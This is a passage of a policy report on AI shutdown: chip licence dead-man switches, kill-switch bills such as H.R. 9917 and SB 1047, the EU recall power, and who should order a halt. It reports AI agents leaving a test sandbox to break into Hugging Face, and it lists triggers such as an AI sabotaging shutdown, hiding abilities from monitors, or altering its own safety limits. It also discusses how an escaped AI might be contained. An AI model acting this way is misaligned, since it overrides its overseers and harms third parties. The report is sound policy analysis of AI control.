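| The owner blocks messages | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| A thief steals the signing key | The thief can stop other people's chips | The thief can license any chip to keep running |
| The authority's servers fail | Nobody can order a stop | Chips stop if the outage outlasts their licences |
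| An enemy attacks the authority | The enemy can prevent a stop order or, with the key, send false ones | The enemy can stop every chip by disabling the licensing service for long enough |
| Someone tampers with the chip | Disabling the circuit that receives the command may be enough | In Petrie's design, the tamperer has to disable most of thousands of blocks |

A kill signal usually fails by leaving chips on, whereas a dead-man switch usually fails by turning them off. The dead-man switch is better against an agent whose owner won't cooperate, but more dangerous when there is no emergency. Used together, a signal could stop cooperative sites within seconds, and expiring licences would eventually stop the others.

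Key theft is one of the worst failures for a dead-man switch, because it defeats the scheme without anyone touching a chip. Petrie's design builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it later. After a theft, the authority therefore couldn't replace the key on chips already in use, and those chips would accept the thief's licences for the rest of their working lives. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Destroying the keys would be just as serious, since no chip could ever get a new licence, so he also wants encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

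Researchers disagree about how much tampering a chip has to resist. Ansari thinks chips only need to show evidence of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That suits a treaty, because inspectors who find a broken seal can confront the owner, but it is less useful in an emergency, when a broken seal means that a dangerous system may still be running. CNAS treats visible evidence of tampering as an intermediate stage, sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, that would be followed by tamper-proof chips.

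With either design, the authority still has to know which chips to stop. In the Brown University scenario, the authority could refuse licences for the servers that the cyber firm leased. Nobody would have to enter the building, the diesel generators wouldn't matter, and other tenants' machines would keep running. But if the agent had also moved to computers whose owners knew nothing about it, those owners would keep requesting and receiving licences. The authority would have to find the infected machines or refuse licences to everyone.

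### Renewing every week or every hour

The main choice in a dead-man switch is how long a licence lasts. Suppose chips run at full speed and each renewal tops a chip up to one full licence period. If the authority decides to stop a chip just after renewing its licence, the chip keeps running for the whole period.

| Licence period | Chips request renewal | Longest run after the authority stops renewing | Failed requests in a row that stop every chip |
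|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Weekly | 7 days | 1 |
| One week | Daily | 7 days | 7 |
| One hour | Hourly | 1 hour | 1 |
| One hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two days, so under weekly licences the attack could have finished before the chips stopped. Hourly licences would have ended it much sooner, but an hour would still have given the agents time to obtain live credentials or copy a large model to other machines.

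More frequent requests protect against brief faults but not against a long outage. If the licensing service is down for seven days, every chip on a weekly licence stops, however often it sent requests. With hourly licences, a one-hour outage stops every chip. A chip cannot distinguish a refused licence from an offline service, so the longest outage it can keep running through is as long as the longest time it can run without authorisation. Changing the renewal period therefore cannot improve one without worsening the other.

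Short licences also create more work. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks. If every block needed its own licence, weekly renewal would take about 1,650 signatures a second and hourly renewal about 280,000. Computers can manage that, but hourly renewal would require the signing keys to be available around the clock, which makes them easier to steal. With weekly renewal, officials could keep the keys offline for most of the week. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection, send licences by satellite or carry them to the site on a storage device.

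The consequences of an outage would be milder if chips slowed down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, 10,000 chips would have the combined capacity of 100, making it impractical to train a leading model. An agent could probably still run, but an hour's work would take it more than four days. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) opposes full-chip kill switches, arguing that some threats don't justify a complete halt and that other work on the same system would suffer. It proposes chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

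Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that would let some work continue without a licence. It might always permit small clusters, or particular models that authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during a shutdown. This is the closest the chip proposals come to a fallback. A government could also use short licences for large clusters without an outage putting everything else at risk. They warn that owners could refuse later changes to the baseline, so a loophole in it might be permanent. A model that seemed safe when officials approved it could also turn out to be dangerous.

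### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these proposals concern, opposes kill switches of any kind. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that in the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese data centers. Nvidia denied the allegation, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Its chief security officer, David Reber, later argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and pointed out that they run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

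Reber called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). As a warning, he cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. He was mainly attacking controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. CNAS had already answered this part of the objection. Its licences would involve no secret monitoring or backdoor, and owners would know about them. They would apply mainly to specialised data center chips, so most scanners and cars would be exempt.

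The hacking objection is harder to answer. Whoever holds the signing keys can affect a very large number of computers, even if the design is public. Splitting the keys among several parties makes them harder to steal, but an enemy can still attack the service that issues the licences. Operators of critical systems would have reason to want a minimum level of computing that nobody could switch off.

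Supporters can point to features already on the market. CNAS mentions the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps, and Ansari mentions Intel's sale of access to extra features on processors that customers already own. These examples show that a company can lock and unlock hardware commercially, but not that a lock would hold against a government or a well-funded smuggler who had the chip in a laboratory. CNAS says that commercial versions usually aren't designed for such attackers.

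Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many countries would refuse to buy chips that another country could turn off. The Chinese regulator's reaction to a mere suspicion supports his view. It also gave Nvidia a commercial reason to rule out kill switches, in addition to the security one. Researchers have proposed sharing the power among several countries, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

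### Chips already sold

A lock on future chips would not affect existing ones. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure enough hardware. Ansari cites a further four years before governed chips would be widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will remain outside any licensing scheme during this transition.

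The share of computing power without locks would shrink quickly if growth continued. Barnett and colleagues cited a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before the scheme would provide about 10% of the total two years after every new chip had a lock. But the amount of unlocked computing power would grow until the lock was in every new chip, and would then fall only as old chips wore out. At the same growth rate, it would be between five and six times larger after 18 months of development, and 100 times larger after four years. The scheme could soon restrict the training of leading models, which takes a large share of the world's chips, but there would still be plenty of unlocked chips for running agents, which takes very few.

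Some existing chips might support a weaker lock. CNAS suggested using firmware to add an early version of the licence to chips about to be shipped to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Petrie also considers firmware the fastest route, but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single point. It would also be hard to persuade owners of chips already in use to install an update whose only purpose was to make the chips stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nonetheless recommends working on licensing now, in parallel with sealed enclosures, to reduce risk in the meantime.

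The scheme would not cover consumer hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues say that their devices could govern only the most advanced AI, and that restricting small-scale computing is practically always futile because anyone can get access to it. Chip licences would therefore work best against an agent that needs a large model on recent hardware, and would do little against one that had spread to home computers and used a model small enough to run on a gaming card.

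### What Congress was considering in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to be able to verify where advanced AI chips are, but it would not let anyone turn them off. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or "pings", in which the chip signals its location when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Pings are the hardest to evade.

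A server in a known place can check a chip's location by pinging it with a challenge and timing the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough for the world and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The result is usually precise only to the level of a country, so it would reveal a smuggled chip but not which building an agent was running in.

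The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill's requirements are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia later announced it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

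Support for the bill grew in November, when a criminal investigation into alleged chip smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, became a political scandal. By then the Senate had added the bill and two others, on chip exports and chipmaking equipment, to its version of the annual defense authorization act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). As of December 3, Congress had not settled the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the measures, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

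Even if the act passed, it would supply only the first piece of a dead-man switch, which is information about which chips are where. An authority needs that information to refuse licences. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before it connects. That would come close to what CNAS proposed. A separate set of bills addresses which official could order an American shutdown.

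### The institute's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide for an extended period, perhaps decades. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it in advance, with several levels, so that an authority could stop only one kind of activity, or stop activity for only a short time.

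Barnett and Scher think the present course of AI development will quite probably lead to human extinction, but their case for an off switch doesn't depend entirely on that forecast. They argue that even people who think a halt is unnecessary should want humanity to be capable of one, and that the same monitoring would help against terrorism. Readers who accept this may still worry, because the ability to monitor and stop AI everywhere is itself a great concentration of power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control under their plan as medium, the same as under today's light regulation. They think a jointly run off switch is safer in this respect than a single country winning control of AI and imposing a halt on everyone else.

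The plan's measures appear in the institute's paper on technical requirements for a halt. Barnett and colleagues rated 35 of them for readiness. Fifteen face no technical hurdle, twelve need significant work and eight have no working prototype. The table gives examples from each of the six groups of measures.

| Purpose | No technical hurdle | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments, inspect data centers | Chips that report their own location |
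| Control chipmaking | Watch for new factories, shut down existing ones | Checks that new chips contain control mechanisms |
| Control computing | Set limits on training, install controls at data centers | Controls inside chips, controls on personal computers |
| Oversee developers | Mandatory reports, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers | AI systems that audit developers |
| Prevent spread | Limit open release, restrict access to powerful models | Models that run only on particular hardware |
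| Restrict research | Keep track of key researchers | None |

The paper rates controls installed at a data center, including kill switches for its chips, as ready. It rates controls built into the chip, which can also include kill switches, as far from ready. An installed switch is enough when someone trustworthy controls the building, either because the operator cooperates or because inspectors are present. A chip that stops even when its owner is hostile is still a research project.

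The paper's appendix on emergency shutdown adds measures for an AI system that has already escaped. Investigators might trace it through internet addresses or hidden marks in the text it produces. Banks and online job platforms could require customers to prove they are human, which would make it harder for an agent to earn money or hire people, and a public campaign could ask people not to cooperate with it. The appendix also recommends automatic circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to contain failures that an AI system causes, which would limit harm even if nobody found the system. The appendix presents these measures as an initial list and gives no estimate of how well any of them would work.

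In November 2025 the institute's researchers turned the plan into a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members limited the scale of AI training and banned some research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries that don't trust one another would check compliance mainly by tracking chips and monitoring how their owners used them. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the draft. It sensibly relies on measures that the institute already rates as ready, but its main purpose is to prevent a dangerous system from being built, so a member state would still need another way to stop one within hours.

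### Who would hold the authority across borders

Barnett and Scher name three possible holders of the off switch: the United States government, the United Nations Security Council and a coalition of states. The US government could act fastest, but it has no authority over a data center in another country. The Security Council can bind every country, but China, the United States, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto, so any of them could block an order against its own companies.

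A coalition could build its agreement into the chips by requiring several governments to sign each licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues mention versions in which any one government's signature is enough and versions that need a majority or all of them. The choice settles who can stop the chips and also how hard it is to steal the means of running them. With five governments, the results would be:

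| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments that have to refuse before chips stop | Keys a thief needs to keep chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | All 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring three signatures looks like a fair compromise among five governments, but two governments have no such middle option. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could turn off the other's chips by refusing, and if one signature were enough, neither could stop the other. For this reason alone, a joint scheme would probably need more than two countries. Its designers would also have to decide what happens when a government doesn't answer, which Ansari lists among the unsolved problems of shared control. He rates the idea as speculative.

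CNAS thought that a few allied governments could get locks into all leading chips, because as of 2023 Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced processors, and the most advanced chipmaking equipment came from the Netherlands. Ansari warns that this opportunity is closing. The locks take years to develop, and other countries can leave them out once they can make comparable chips.

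China matters most here, and by autumn 2026 it had begun to talk with the United States about AI emergencies. On September 25, after a summit between the two presidents, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel could save time when, as in the Hugging Face attack, neither the victim nor the developer knows whose agents are responsible. If agents ever cross between American and Chinese networks, one government could use the channel to ask the other to investigate. The announcements included no shared licences or inspections and gave neither side power over chips or data centers in the other's territory. If an American official reported an agent running in Shanghai, Beijing would decide whether to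 stop it.

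## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival designs for who gives the order

Even if the agent were running in Virginia instead of Shanghai, it wouldn't be clear which American official could order a shutdown. Several bills before Congress in 2026 tried to settle this. The one most directly about shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The company would carry out the order, and the department would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

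### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, if they and their affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, the system's national-security capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available.

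On a literal reading, the revenue test would not cover a developer for a model released in September 2026 until at least 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. Yet dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear in new models. The Secretary could probably fix this when updating the definitions, for example by counting revenue from a whole family of models.

The tests would also miss the hypothetical cyber firm in the Brown University scenario, a mid-sized company that runs its adapted agent itself. It would probably fail the revenue test and perhaps the requirement to offer the system to others. The model's original developer would be covered but has no control over the firm's copy. The bill also allows orders only to covered companies, so the Secretary could not send one to a data center operator or internet provider merely because the agent was using its building or cables. This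 excludes most of the people who could act on the upper rungs of the Brown ladder.

### The capability companies would have to maintain

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the system's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
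- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graded measures for cases where there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. These include slowing the system, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving operations in this way is the bill's only provision for a fallback, and the Secretary could decide not to require it. The provision would not help a hospital whose supplier had no tested replacement.

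The bill similarly requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but doesn't explicitly require this when the Secretary issues an emergency order. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A court might interpret that phrase as a duty to weigh the side effects, but the wording only requires the order to be proportionate to the incident, not to the harm a shutdown would do.

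Companies would also not have to test the capability. The department would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, about three months after the compulsory rules were due. Federal officials would not check whether a shutdown had worked until a company reported carrying out an order.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

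- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains access to its own weights without permission.

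Only the second item requires any harm. In an emergency, officials could therefore act before anyone died against a system that was evading its monitors. But models often do trivial things their developers didn't intend. A chatbot that persistently flattered its users to keep them talking could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. Setting a trigger (the condition that must be met before officials may order an emergency measure) is hard when they are unsure what a system is doing.

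The condition that an incident "has occurred" is narrower than some supporters suggest. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase resembles the standard for the graded measures in the rules, not for an order. Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to an episode earlier in 2026, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The office says the problem was that the models were very good at hacking. A dangerous ability is not a covered incident, so the bill might not have authorised the Commerce Department's order.

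### From report to order to appeal

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding that a covered incident had occurred, but neither could veto the decision. The company would then have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied.

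The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal, so the department's review could take up to a week from the order. The company could also petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, also without a deadline.

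Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably matter more than the fine to a very large company determined to keep its AI running.

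A clause near the end of the bill weakens these penalties by excusing violations that result from a technical defect, if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty report, but it could also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency and was later repaired in time.

### Applying the bill to the July breach

Drafting of the bill began before Lieu and Moran could have known what had happened in the breach, although Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raised the concern that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before they introduced the bill, but the copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The early drafting may explain why the bill fits the breach so poorly.

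Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles to applying the bill to the breach. The breach began inside a structured test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Lieu's office instead names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model responsible. If a model already on sale was involved, the second obstacle would be weaker, but the first would remain.

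A government lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were outside it. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still trying to solve the test's tasks, and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that view, the system may not have been pursuing an unintended goal, although OpenAI surely did not intend it to break into another company.

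The order would also have come late. During the attack nobody knew whose agents were responsible, so the Secretary would not have known which company to order to stop. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. By then it had halted the models involved. The required shutdown capability might have helped more than the order, because a company that must be able to shut down a whole family of models has a reason to keep a list of its copies. OpenAI overlooked one copy until July 29.

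Congress could remove the main uncertainty with a small change, ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts without permission on computers outside the test. It could also cover models that a large developer uses internally. Covering these models would matter more over time, because in 2026 developers did some of their most dangerous work on models they had not yet released.

### Where the bill stood in December

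At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. He told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session". His chances of passing it looked better in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, with at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats also elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction.

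The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would oversee leading developers more broadly than Lieu's and includes an emergency power. The commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* notes that this power applies only to catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries or at damage on the scale of a billion dollars. That threshold is much higher than Lieu's. In late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. On November 19 Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the outline doesn't specify what evidence would meet that standard.

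### Leaving the decision with developers

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler design. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*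 that senators did not expect this bill or the rival bills from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley to advance.

Paul's question is a good one to ask about a law that covers every "advanced" model. Lieu's cost and revenue tests mostly resolve it by excluding smaller systems, though some of those could also be dangerous.

California's legislature had passed a similar requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer controlled, so it didn't extend to downloaded copies. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, taking into account the risk to critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed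 a way to stop the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. Lieu's bill gives hardware owners no such role.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The spread of capable small models since then supports him on that point. But a size limit still covers some dangerous models even if it misses others, and Newsom later returned to the idea.

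### California's second attempt

On September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to study the kill switch requirement he had vetoed. The order asked the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services for recommendations by November 16. It did not require anyone to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* makes clear. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agencies had to consider whether a compulsory kill switch was technically feasible and would work, with independent experts continuing to verify that it did. Lieu's bill does not provide for this continuing verification.

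The agencies also considered placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom wanted reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hacking. This wider reporting would close much of the gap that the July breach exposes in Lieu's bill.

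The recommendations, published on November 18, went beyond the order's questions. Bureau of AI reports that they call for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. That wording would cover a model still in the laboratory. But like the SAFE AI Act outline, they let whoever holds the power decide what counts as an emergency. The governor-elect said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

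A state's power to order a shutdown would be limited, since customers and data centers are spread across the country. But many leading developers are headquartered in California, and an order to a developer there could stop the copies it runs elsewhere. Congress could also take this power away from states. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations in several areas of AI safety, while Trahan's revision and Lieu's own position would leave stricter state laws in place.

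### Europe's recall power

The European Union already has a law that goes further on paper than any of the American bills. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it when "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of Lieu's maximum daily fine.

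The power resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. The Commission would normally gather documents or evaluate the model before acting, and the Act gives providers procedural rights, including a right to be heard. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the July breach would have been hard to handle under it too. Even a successful recall would reach only the copies that the provider or its customers could still disable.

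In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to provide for AI shutdowns, but the government rejected it. The bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, already brought large data centers under cybersecurity regulation and let the Secretary of State direct regulated organizations to act against threats to national security. A minister might be able to use that power against an AI system attacking other networks. But the bill was designed for attacks on a regulated organization's own systems, not for attacks on others by an AI agent running in a regulated data center.

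| Design | Who decides | When a shutdown is allowed | Main check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Appeals court, without a deadline |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company chooses | None from outside the company |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Under conditions the developer sets in advance | Lawsuit by the state's attorney general |
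| California's 2026 recommendations | The state | In an "emergency" | Not yet settled |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate" | Provider's right to be heard, then the EU's courts |

### Minister, developer, court or several together

The arguments for leaving the decision with developers are mainly speed and knowledge. Developers run the monitors, know where the copies of their models are and can act within minutes. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use Lieu's bill to stop a cyber intrusion immediately, and the 15-day reporting period suggests he is right. He also warns that a legal minimum can become a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the minimum and stop trying to do better.

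But a developer that profits from a system has a reason to keep it on. OpenAI's staff let a test continue on June 27 although they had traced a security alert to it, and nobody outside the company could have overruled them. Kennedy's bill would not have changed that. Supporters of letting an official give the order also argue that it would not slow the industry down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust AI in riskier jobs if somebody can stop it. That may be true of a reliable mechanism, but a customer might trust a supplier less if an official could shut off its AI without warning.

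Ministers can consider harm to people who aren't the company's customers, and can see intelligence that the company can't. They are also, in principle, accountable to voters. But they depend on companies for the facts, so they may act too late. They may also act too broadly, to avoid blame for a disaster.

A court is the most impartial of the three, but it needs evidence and argument, which take time. Colgan and colleagues regard a court order as the realistic way to deal with an unwilling data center operator, but the agents in the July breach moved much faster than a court could. It seems better to let someone else give the order and have a judge review it within days. Lieu's bill follows this sequence but sets no deadline for the judge.

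Requiring several parties to agree makes abuse harder and delay more likely. Lieu's consultation requirement is a weak version, because the Secretary can go ahead over the other officials' objections and all three work for the same president. A stronger arrangement would let the developer, the Secretary or an independent monitor order a short halt alone, but require a judge's approval to continue it beyond a few days. A mistaken halt would then end by itself, and officials would have time to collect evidence when a halt was justified. The main drawback is that customers might suffer several short interruptions, so a tested fallback would still matter.

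### The blacklisting of Anthropic

A recent dispute gives some grounds for the fear that an administration would use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public disagreement. In April the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered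 Anthropic's challenge.

The two decisions were preliminary and dealt with different statutes, so they don't settle how far a government may go. But they show that a court can act within about four weeks against a measure it considers pretextual, and that another court may leave a similar measure in place. The District of Columbia Circuit would also review orders under Lieu's bill.

A shutdown order could do more damage in four weeks than the blacklisting did. The blacklisting threatened Anthropic's government work and its business with defense contractors, but the company could still sell to everyone else. An order under Lieu's bill could stop sales to all customers at once. Many would move to a competitor, and some wouldn't come back even if a court later ruled for the company.

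An official looking for a pretext would probably claim that a model had concealed an ability from its monitors, because a claim that it had killed 10 people would be easy to disprove. Developers' safety reports sometimes describe such concealment, although the testing exclusion would rule out evidence from structured tests. The Secretary would then judge the company's request for reconsideration. Information the company gave the department would be exempt from public records laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and security but make it harder for outsiders to assess the claim.

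The power to suspend particular users creates a separate danger. An order may include any of the four capabilities, one of which is suspending an account that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. The Secretary would first have to find a covered incident and make the order proportionate to it, but Congress could remove much of the danger by limiting suspensions to accounts connected with the incident.

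An official can also misuse the power by withholding an order. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and the report does not prove favouritism. But under Lieu's bill only the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order, so if the Secretary were protecting a company, no judge or independent auditor could issue one instead.

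Supporters can reasonably answer that the government already improvises. The export order against Anthropic and the supply-chain designation both relied on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, and neither law was designed to make officials prove that an AI system was out of control. A dedicated statute could set a clearer standard, but it would restrain an administration only if it replaced the improvised powers. H.R. 9917 doesn't stop officials from using export law or a supply-chain designation when they can't show that a covered incident has occurred.

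## Deciding when to pull the switch: RAND's rogue-AI exercise

A statute can specify who may order a shutdown and on what grounds, but that person must still decide whether to give the order, probably before anyone is sure what is happening. In 2025 RAND put this decision to policy analysts and current and former American officials in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting that spring.

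### An attack of unknown origin

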